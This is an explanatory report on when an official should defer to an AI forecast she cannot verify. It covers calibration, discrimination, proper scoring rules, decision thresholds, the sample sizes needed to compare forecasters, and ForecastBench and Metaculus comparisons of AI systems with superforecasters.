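# When to defer to an AI forecast that is more accurate than your own and that you cannot check

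## What does it mean to defer to a forecast you cannot check?

A forecast assigns a probability to a stated event before anyone knows the outcome. People have long taken forecasts from others who know more than they do, such as weather services, doctors and polling analysts. They now also get them from AI systems, which perform about as well as skilled humans on some kinds of questions, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with an AI forecasting company. People who receive these forecasts often cannot check them but must still decide what to do.

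Suppose an official who manages a country's grain reserve thinks it 30% likely that a neighbouring country will ban wheat exports before 30 September. An AI system with a better record than hers on trade questions puts the probability at 90%. She has to decide this week, while wheat is cheap, whether to buy more. After a ban it would be expensive or unavailable, but if she buys and no ban comes, the ministry will have paid to store grain it did not need.

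She defers to the system if she uses its 90% in place of her own 30%, and overrides it if she keeps her 30% or lowers the system's number to 60% because she only partly trusts it. In this report, the overseer is the person who must decide how far to rely on an AI's forecast.

### What makes a forecast good

A forecast needs a number and a precisely stated event, and experts often give neither. Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters" (people with records of exceptional accuracy), complained at a June panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A vaguely stated event is as much of a problem. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use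 between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The wheat question is also too vague until someone decides whether an export quota counts as a ban. Once the terms are fixed and the outcome is known, the question resolves and the forecast can be scored.

Tetlock told the same panel that good forecasting depends on two properties. One is calibration, which means, for example, that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The other is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. Tetlock and most statisticians call this resolution, but this report uses the term discrimination.

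A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Someone who gives 55% to every day that turns out wet and 45% to every day that turns out dry discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since it rains on all of the 55% days. Poor calibration is easier to correct for, because a user who has noticed the pattern can read "55%" as "rain" and "45%" as "dry", but she can't work out from a constant 30% which days will be wet.

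Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, depends on both properties, and scoring rules express it as a single number. That number also depends on how hard the questions were. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a meteorologists' guide to judging forecasts, gives the example of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast of high quality but little value. So the AI system's "better record" should mean a better record on the same questions the official answered, or at least on questions as hard.

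### Taking over someone else's number

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defines complete deference exactly, using the example of a weather forecaster. Given that her probability for rain is 60%, Elga's own is 60%, and the same holds for any other probability she might give. He defers both to her information, because she has everything he has and more, and to her judgment, meaning how she gets from information to a probability.

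A forecaster can have good information but poor judgment, or good judgment but incomplete information. If she has all the data but is plainly drunk, her judgment does not deserve such trust. In another of Elga's cases, the forecaster's judgment is fine, but the person consulting her has been secretly seeding the clouds. Unaware of this, she gives rain a 5% probability. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. If her probabilities are P′ and his extra information is X, his probability for rain should be P′(rain given X) instead of P′(rain).

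The seeding is a private cue, which is information about a case that the overseer has and the forecast does not reflect. The official would have one if the neighbour's trade minister had told her by phone that no ban was planned. She would have to imagine how a human adviser would respond to this information, but she can sometimes enter it into an AI system and ask again, if she is free to disclose it.

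Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. An overseer who defers therefore needs at least a rough idea of which forecasts would be reasons to doubt the forecaster.

Philosophers disagree about whether an overseer who has a better forecast should still weigh her own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the view that the AI's output should replace them, because if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own evidence back in will on average make the result worse. Lange rejects this view for AI systems. He argues that their reasoning is opaque and that their general success tempts users to assume the system has already accounted for whatever they know. He thinks the user should treat the output as one weighty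 reason alongside her own.

The two views are closer in practice than they sound. Lange's rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. An official who finds none of these ends up at 90% on either view, though Lange's rule also requires the official to look for them.

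*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It denies that high predictive accuracy makes an AI system a genuine expert, and it opposes the idea that humans would be obliged to rely on one. That may be right about expertise, but the official still has to decide whether to defer to the forecast. A forecast can be good evidence about wheat exports whether or not its source is an expert, just as a barometer reading can be good evidence about the weather.

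### Why the forecast cannot be checked

"Cannot check" covers three different situations, and they leave the overseer with different evidence.

Sometimes an official cannot follow the reasoning behind a forecast, because the system returns only a number or because its argument is too long or too specialised for her to audit. Telling the Future says that its author would need a week for research that an AI system can do in half an hour, and describes a system that read Amharic results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board to answer a tournament question. An official who cannot read Amharic and does not have a week to spare gains little from being shown such material.

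She still has the forecast itself and the system's record on resolved questions. *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains that an onlooker can infer from an expert's belief that evidence exists, even when she does not know what it is. A jump from 30% to 90% suggests that something in the system's sources points strongly towards a ban, provided that evidence has usually supported its high forecasts. She can also check whether any of Lange's four grounds for withholding deference applies, without having to reconstruct the argument.

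In other cases she could follow the reasoning, but the outcome comes after the decision. The wheat question resolves on 30 September, and she must decide now whether to buy. The outcome will help only with later decisions of this kind. For this one, she has to rely on earlier questions that have resolved, and on a judgment that they resemble the present one. Export bans by this neighbour may be too rare to give her many such questions. There is less of this evidence at longer horizons. Few people have a scored set of twenty-year forecasts, and some of the old ones, like the 1964 prediction about data storage, cannot be scored with any confidence.

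The hardest case is when nobody will ever observe the outcome. Suppose the system also forecasts that the probability of a ban would fall to 40% if the ministry offered the neighbour a long-term purchase contract. If the ministry makes no offer, there will be no outcome to check this forecast against. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) list other examples in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, including the causal effects of policies and questions whose true answer would cost too much to establish.

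Even a conditional forecast that resolves can mislead someone who wants to know what her action would cause. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how a market might correctly forecast higher mortality with a health intervention than without it, even though the intervention works, because governments adopt it only when mortality is already high. Similarly, ministries may offer contracts mostly to neighbours who are about to close their borders. The official can check the system's record on conditional forecasts whose conditions were met, but those cases are not a random sample of the ones she cares about.

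Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against a better-informed forecast when the outcome is missing. In their market, people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts, and after every forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. When it closes, it pays all but the last few participants according to how well their forecasts agree with the final one, which is made by someone who has seen all the others. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the participants are rational, share a prior and hold pieces of information that are independent of one another given the outcome.

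Experiments on self-resolving markets have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, describes one in which participants watched draws from an urn. The self-resolving markets estimated the share of black balls as accurately as ordinary markets, but participants may not have understood the difference between the two. In another comparison, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market. In one experiment, all three treatment groups did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so it is doubtful that they had any knowledge to pool.

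The idea has a more specific weakness for the official, because it requires a reference forecaster who knows more than the one being tested, and the AI system may be the best-informed forecaster she can find. She could use a second AI system as the reference, but if both draw on the same news reports, their information is not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### When the event fails

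Suppose 30 September passes without a ban. The official's colleagues will say the AI was wrong. They may mean that the event it forecast as likely did not happen, which is true. They may also mean that 90% was a bad probability to give, but this does not follow, because events correctly given a 90% probability do not happen one time in ten.

People easily confuse a probability with a yes-or-no prediction. In a discussion of election forecasts, Pew Research Center cites the columnist David Leonhardt's observation that people understand repeated rolls of a die but, when shown a probability for a single event, tend to ask whether it will happen.

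A single outcome is still some evidence about the probability. Suppose the probability of a ban was either the system's 90% or the official's 30%. The absence of a ban is then seven times as likely under the official's number (70%) as under the system's (10%). If the two track records had justified odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the system's number, the absence of a ban cuts those odds to 20 to 7, a little under 3 to 1, so the system's number is still more likely to be right.

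More outcomes make it easier to judge a forecaster's calibration, but only slowly, and ten outcomes reveal only extreme miscalibration. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, consider ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. A calibrated forecaster expects seven to happen, with a standard error of about 1.4 events, so anything from five to nine is consistent with good calibration.

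Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer than telling a good forecaster from a coin flip. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster of presidential elections whose favourite wins 89% of the time (*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, 2024). This forecaster would need seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who flips a coin. To have the same chance against a rival with a skill of 85%, it would need 2,588 years.

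Counting each state as a separate test doesn't help much either, because a polling error in one state usually recurs in others. Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of measured accuracy, over N contests in each of T elections, as σ²(1−ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong call and ρ is the correlation between errors within one election. Extra contests shrink only the first term. If ρ were 0.2, fifty state results from one election would carry about as much information as five independent ones.

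AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a year, so their records grow much faster than an election forecaster's. But their questions can also be correlated. Five hundred trade questions that resolved during a single trade war provide far fewer than five hundred independent tests of accuracy.

Whether to defer depends on how often, and on which questions, the system gives bad probabilities. You cannot learn this from a list of events it rated as likely that did not happen, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have such a list too.

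### Belief, decision and what is worth wanting

So far, deferring has meant adopting the system's probability as one's own. The official could also defer only in her decision, acting as if the probability were 90% while still believing it is 30%, perhaps because her ministry's rules require her to. Or she could accept the 90% forecast and still decline to buy, because the money would do more good elsewhere.

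Some decisions do not require her to settle the disagreement. If buying early costs 10 million and being caught by a ban without stocks costs 40 million, she should buy whenever the probability of a ban exceeds 25%. Both forecasts are above that threshold. If buying early costs 20 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and her decision depends on which forecast she believes.

The consequences of errors belong in this step, not in the forecast. JWGFVR allows that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when missing it would be very harmful. That can work for a service whose users all face the same consequences. An overseer who faces different ones is better off with an unadjusted 5% forecast and a low threshold for acting on it, because she cannot tell how much someone else has raised a forecast out of caution.

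Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with human judgment and responsibility from there on. One reason to agree is that a decision needs more than a probability. Telling the Future is enthusiastic about AI forecasting but concedes that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome on its own. They also want to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less so.

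The other reason is that decisions rest on values. Kayyem measures success in a disaster by the harm avoided, so 4,000 deaths where there might have been 100,000 counts as success. A forecaster can estimate both figures. But no outcome can settle whether that is the right standard, or how much public money should be spent to prevent a winter of expensive bread, and a record of accurate forecasts gives nobody authority on either question. If the system's output were "buy now" instead of "90%", the official could not tell how much of the advice was a probability and how much was a view about what her country should care about. The system's record alone gives her a case for deferring to it on the probability, but not on the values.

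She still has to decide what to do with the 90% itself. For that, she needs to know how to measure a forecaster's quality, whether a person with the worse record can tell where the better forecaster has gone wrong, and how much weight to give a number she cannot verify.

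## How do proper scoring rules measure the quality of a forecast?

The official uses the AI system's 90% because the system has a better record than she does. To compare the two records, she needs a rule that scores each forecast against its outcome, so that she can average the scores over many questions. But some natural-looking rules reward forecasters for stating probabilities they do not believe.

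### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. If no ban comes by 30 September, the system's 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the official's 30% forecast scores 0.09. If a ban does come, the system scores 0.01 and the official 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

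Brier proposed the rule for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those in common use now. He worried about forecasters who "hedge" by working out which forecast will score best instead of working out the weather, and he wanted a score that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way".

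The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is the natural logarithm of that probability, with a minus sign added here so that lower is again better. If there is no ban, the system scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and the official −ln 0.7 = 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. The rule dates back at least to 1952, according to Gneiting and Raftery's review *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005).

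The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If a forecaster gives a ban a 99.9% chance instead of 99% and no ban comes, her Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, but her logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9. If she gives it a 100% chance, her logarithmic score is infinite, and her average stays infinite however accurate her later forecasts are.

### Why honest forecasts get the best expected score

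Suppose the chance of a ban is p and the forecaster reports r. With probability p she scores (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p she scores r². Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on her report, and (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. She therefore gets the lowest expected score by reporting p, provided her forecast does not change the chance of a ban.

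A rule with this property is proper, and it is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. If p is the probability the forecaster believes, she expects to score best by reporting it. p can also be the actual frequency of such events, in which case the best long-run score goes to whoever reports that frequency. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Reporting r instead of p worsens the expected score by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is zero only when r = p.

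Skill cannot reduce the remaining term, p(1 − p). A forecaster who knows the chance is exactly 90% still expects to score 0.09.

Absolute error is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected error is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r. This is linear in r, so her best report is 100% if p is above one half and 0% if it is below. Someone who thinks a ban 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 if she says so and only 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Under the Brier score, she expects 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. A ministry that ranked its advisers by absolute error would therefore give them a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

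Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of 1. Absolute error therefore ranks the second person as more accurate, even though one of the colours is certain to be drawn.

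Another popular measure is the share of events called correctly, counting any forecast above 50% as a "yes". Gneiting and Raftery's review classifies it as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't expect to score better by misstating their beliefs, but one who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%, so the measure can't show whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if she wants a good expected score. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) saw little reason to assume that forecasters do. For instance, someone who will be hired only if she ranks first may do better by gambling on extreme forecasts. An AI system's developers can train it to minimise a proper score, much as statisticians use such scores to fit their models, and this pushes its outputs towards the frequencies in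 its training data. DeGroot and Fienberg were mainly interested in using scores to compare forecasters, which is also what the official needs to do.

### Better calibrated and more accurate

The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts, all stating f_k, and the event happens in a share o_k of them. The event happens in a share ō of all N cases. Then

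Brier score = Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)²/N − Σ n_k(o_k − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum is miscalibration, which Murphy called reliability. It is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often the event happened when she gave it. The second sum is discrimination, which is subtracted because it improves the score. It grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall average. The last term is the uncertainty of the events, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

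*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains miscalibration and discrimination more intuitively, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. Miscalibration is how much this replacement lowers the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a forecaster who always states the overall average. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score can be split in a similar way.

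Suppose three people forecast the same long list of events, half of which happen. Ann says 50% every time. Bob says 80% for half of the events and 20% for the rest, and he is perfectly calibrated. Carol says 95% for half of the events and 5% for the rest, but the events in those two groups happen 85% and 15% of the time.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Observed frequencies | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
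|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bob | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carol | 95% or 5% | 85% or 15% | 0.01 | 0.1225 | 0.1375 |

The uncertainty term is 0.25 for all three, so Carol's score is 0.25 − 0.1225 + 0.01 = 0.1375. She is the most accurate of the three, even though she is worse calibrated than Ann and Bob. Ann is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular event, so an official who hears that an AI system is "well calibrated" should ask how it and its rivals scored on the same questions.

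If the official knows about Carol's overconfidence, she can read 95% as 85% and 5% as 15%, which lowers the score to 0.1275. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that such a correction improves any strictly proper score, as long as the forecaster was miscalibrated and the corrected values can be stated. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that no such statistical correction can improve discrimination.

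The correction works only if there are enough past forecasts to estimate the observed frequencies and the forecaster keeps erring in the same way. Brier reported 85 real forecasts in five groups. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. That looks like severe overconfidence, but the groups are too small to justify treating later forecasts of "80% or more" as exactly 50%.

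### What a score assumes about decisions

There are infinitely many proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery's review shows how to build one for yes-or-no questions from any convex curve (one that bends upwards like a bowl). If higher scores are now better, the expected score for reporting r when the chance is p is the height, at p, of the line that touches the curve at r. This line never rises above the curve, and it meets the curve at p when r = p, so no other report has a higher expected score.

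All of these scores reward honesty, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose Carol had said 99% and 1% instead of 95% and 5%, with the events still happening 85% and 15% of the time. Her Brier score would be 0.147, still better than Bob's 0.16. Her logarithmic score would be 0.70, much worse than Bob's 0.50 and slightly worse than Ann's 0.69. Whether Carol's forecasts are better than Ann's then depends on what someone plans to use them for.

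Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that, under some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of the losses from acting on the forecast in many simple decisions, each with its own threshold. Levinstein gives the example of someone who has a probability for rain but does not yet know whether she will use it to decide whether to carry an umbrella, how to travel or what to bet. She can judge the probability by the average loss from acting on it across the decisions she might face.

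For the Brier score, the calculation is short. Suppose the official buys wheat whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold t. That is the right policy if a needless purchase costs t and being caught by a ban without stocks costs 1 − t, in some unit of money. If a ban comes, a forecast of r lets her down at every threshold above r, because she doesn't buy. Adding up those losses gives

∫ from r to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²/2.

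If no ban comes, the forecast lets her down at every threshold below r, because she buys for nothing, and the losses add up to

∫ from 0 to r of t dt = r²/2.

The Brier score is twice the average loss of someone who is equally likely to face any threshold between 0 and 100%.

The logarithmic score comes from the same calculation, with each threshold t weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)). A threshold of 1% or 99% then counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Carol's 99% forecasts ruin her logarithmic score because they mislead people who should act only when they are nearly certain, and those people's thresholds are weighted heavily.

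A forecaster with the better score can therefore be the worse guide to a particular decision. Suppose the official faces 200 decisions like the one about wheat, half of which end in a ban. A needless purchase wastes 1 million and an unprepared ban costs 9 million, so she should buy when the chance of a ban is above 10%. Bob's forecasts are always above 10%, so using them means buying every time and wasting 100 million. If she uses Carol's original forecasts, she buys only when Carol says 95%. She then wastes 15 million on needless purchases and loses 135 million on 15 bans to which Carol had given a 5% chance. Her total loss is 150 million with Carol's forecasts, compared with 100 million with Bob's.

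At a threshold of 50%, where either mistake costs 5 million, Bob's 40 mistakes cost 200 million and Carol's 30 cost 150 million. Carol is the better guide at thresholds between 15% and 85%, and Bob is better between 5% and 15% and between 85% and 95%. At all other thresholds, their forecasts lead to the same decisions. Carol has the better Brier score because the score weights all thresholds equally and her forecasts are the better guide at most of them.

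Levinstein concludes that the right scoring rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. The Brier score is a poor choice for rare disasters. If the true chance is 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead raises a forecaster's expected Brier penalty by only 0.00008, but raises her expected logarithmic penalty by about 0.014. A ministry that should prepare whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% would fail to prepare if it relied on her forecast, and her Brier score would barely reflect the error. An overseer who knows her decision threshold can apply it to the system's past forecasts and add up the losses that the resulting decisions would have caused.

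### When one forecaster is better for every decision

An overseer can sometimes tell which of two forecasters is at least as useful to her without knowing her threshold. DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster "at least as refined" as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can make them behave like the second one's. Suppose the official has corrected Carol's forecasts to 85% and 15%. If she flipped one in fourteen of them at random, from high to low or low to high, events in the high group would happen 80% of the time and events in the low group 20% of the time, just as with Bob's forecasts. Since she could always add this noise herself, Bob's forecasts can't be more useful to her than Carol's corrected ones, whatever her threshold is.

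DeGroot (1987) concludes in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that you would therefore prefer the more refined forecaster's forecast to the other's for any decision, whatever you value. Every strictly proper score will also rank her higher. For calibrated forecasters and yes-or-no events, it is enough to check that using one forecaster's forecasts leads to no greater average loss than using the other's at any threshold.

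In many pairs of forecasters, neither passes this test against the other. Suppose Dave is certain about 36% of the events, and right about all of them, and says 50% for the rest. He is calibrated, and his Brier score is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, the same as Bob's. Over the official's 200 decisions, Dave's forecasts would cost her less than Bob's at the 10% threshold (64 million against 100 million) but more at the 50% threshold (320 million against 200 million). Whether a single score ranks Dave above Bob, below him or level with him depends on how much weight it gives each threshold.

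Other people's opinions can still add information to a refined forecaster's. In an example of DeGroot's, two calibrated experts only ever say 25% or 75%, and the event happens exactly when their forecasts agree. Someone who hears both forecasts therefore knows the outcome, though either alone is a weak guide. According to DeGroot and Fienberg, a second opinion adds nothing when, among the cases in which the better forecaster states a given probability, the event happens equally often whatever the other person says. The official's worse record does not show that her forecasts meet this condition.

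### How many questions does a comparison need?

The frequencies in these examples are exact, but a real record covers a limited number of questions, so luck affects the scores. The best way to reduce this effect is to compare two forecasters on the same questions, subtracting one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. A hard question raises both scores, so much of its difficulty cancels out.

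If the differences have a standard deviation of s over n independent questions, a 95% confidence interval for the average gap extends about 1.96 × s/√n on either side. If s is 0.15 and the observed gap is 0.01, the interval excludes zero only when n is at least (1.96 × 0.15/0.01)², or about 860 questions. An observed gap of 0.02 needs about 216 questions, and a gap of 0.05 needs about 35. But if the true gap is 0.01, a test with 860 questions will miss it about half the time, because the observed gap will fall below 0.01 that often by chance. An 80% chance of detecting it requires nearly 1,800 questions.

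Without pairing, the comparison requires many more questions. Suppose the two forecasters answer different questions of the same average difficulty, and their scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, close to Bob's 0.24. Each would then have to answer about 4,800 questions before a gap of 0.01 between their average scores could be distinguished from chance.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and more questions are needed if their score differences are positively correlated. Suppose questions come in groups of 20, each group about one trade dispute, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 860 to about 2,500. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can average the differences within each group and treat each average as one independent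 observation.

Differences in question difficulty can mislead an overseer even when the samples are huge. On events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, far better than Carol's 0.1375, even though he can't tell which of these events are more likely. Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids this problem. For political events, they should also forecast on the same date, because an AI system that answers the day before a vote has an easier task than an official who answered a month earlier.

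Meteorologists try to adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a simple reference forecast, usually the long-run average. Carol's skill is 1 − 0.1375/0.25 = 0.45, and the skill of the man who always says 5% is zero. This adjustment is only partial, because events with the same base rate can differ in how predictable they are. A coin toss and a central bank's next decision might both have a base rate of 50%, but a forecaster can find clues about the bank's decision in the newspapers. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, though Murphy showed that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

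Schervish distinguishes between comparing forecasters to find out who has done better and comparing them to decide who will do better. A method that suits one purpose may not suit the other. The official wants to know who will do better, so even if the system beat her on 2,000 questions about tariffs and quotas, she still has to judge whether the wheat question resembles them.

### Which forecast is wrong?

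Even if the question is typical, the score describes the system's performance over many cases. Suppose that events the system puts at 90% happen 90% of the time. A better-informed forecaster might give half of them 99% and the other half 81%. The system's average score on them would be 0.09, the same as if 90% were the best available forecast for every one.

The ban on wheat exports could be one of the 81% events. The system's forecast would then be too high, and the official could not tell this from its record, however long. She would need a private cue that distinguishes the two kinds of event.

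## How accurate are AI forecasters, and on which questions is that known?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Both use questions whose answers nobody knows at the time of the forecast, so a system cannot have learned the answers in training. There is much less evidence about how accurate AI systems are on questions about the distant future, the effects of policies, or AI itself.

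### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data on subjects such as armed conflict, economic indicators and share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Market questions are more often about one-off events, so they are more like the official's question about wheat exports.

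ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and these superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

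None of these p-values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data.

The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, two years apart, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, is the first AI system from a named developer to rank above them on market questions. But Dominus's 95% intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely (−0.0354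 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi).

The adjustment assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. The comparison is unfair to the newer systems if AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, and unfair to the humans if markets happen to do badly on the recent questions.

AI systems look stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that such questions reward looking up data and working out base rates, which language models do well. It also says that its results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the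 results yet.

### Good Judgment's objections

The best-known criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It would lose customers if they thought a cheap AI system was just as good, but its objections can be checked against the data.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's human forecasts were fixed in 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised research found that teams consistently did better than individuals. The benchmark uses the median of the 39 forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but not what the forecasters would have gained by arguing with one another. Matching this median therefore does not show that an AI can match a superforecasting team at its best.

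Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. The benchmark's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one noted that if enough AI entries are tested, one of the entries will eventually beat the human score by luck.

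The most technical objection is that a model can look accurate by repeating market prices, without adding anything to them. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model that only repeats prices would be no use to an official who can look them up herself, and she couldn't use its score to judge how accurate it would be on a question that has no market.

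Dominus calculated how much of the scores copying could explain. The benchmark uses a 100-point version of the Brier score, on which always answering 50% earns 50. Repeating the price in the prompt would earn about 70.9, and repeating the newer price from the day the forecasts were due, 72.3. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying alone can't account for either score. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right".

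The objection does hold for most AI entries, though. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

No entry demonstrably beat the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system did beat it on an uncorrected test (p = 0.004), and Dominus considers that test fair because the institute had already singled out the system. But the institute chose the system for its position on the same leaderboard, so luck may still explain part of its lead.

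Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasts can contain information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, using 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system did slightly worse than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The questions had already resolved, so the researchers had to screen out later news that might have given away the answers.

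Good Judgment prefers a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market's accuracy. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. For instance, they kept their forecast of a September 2025 cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That difference changes the Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year, so the test is too small to rank good forecasters.

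### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and many AI systems ("bots") forecast the same events over the same period. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts and scores the two teams against each other. A score below zero means that the Pros did better.

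| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

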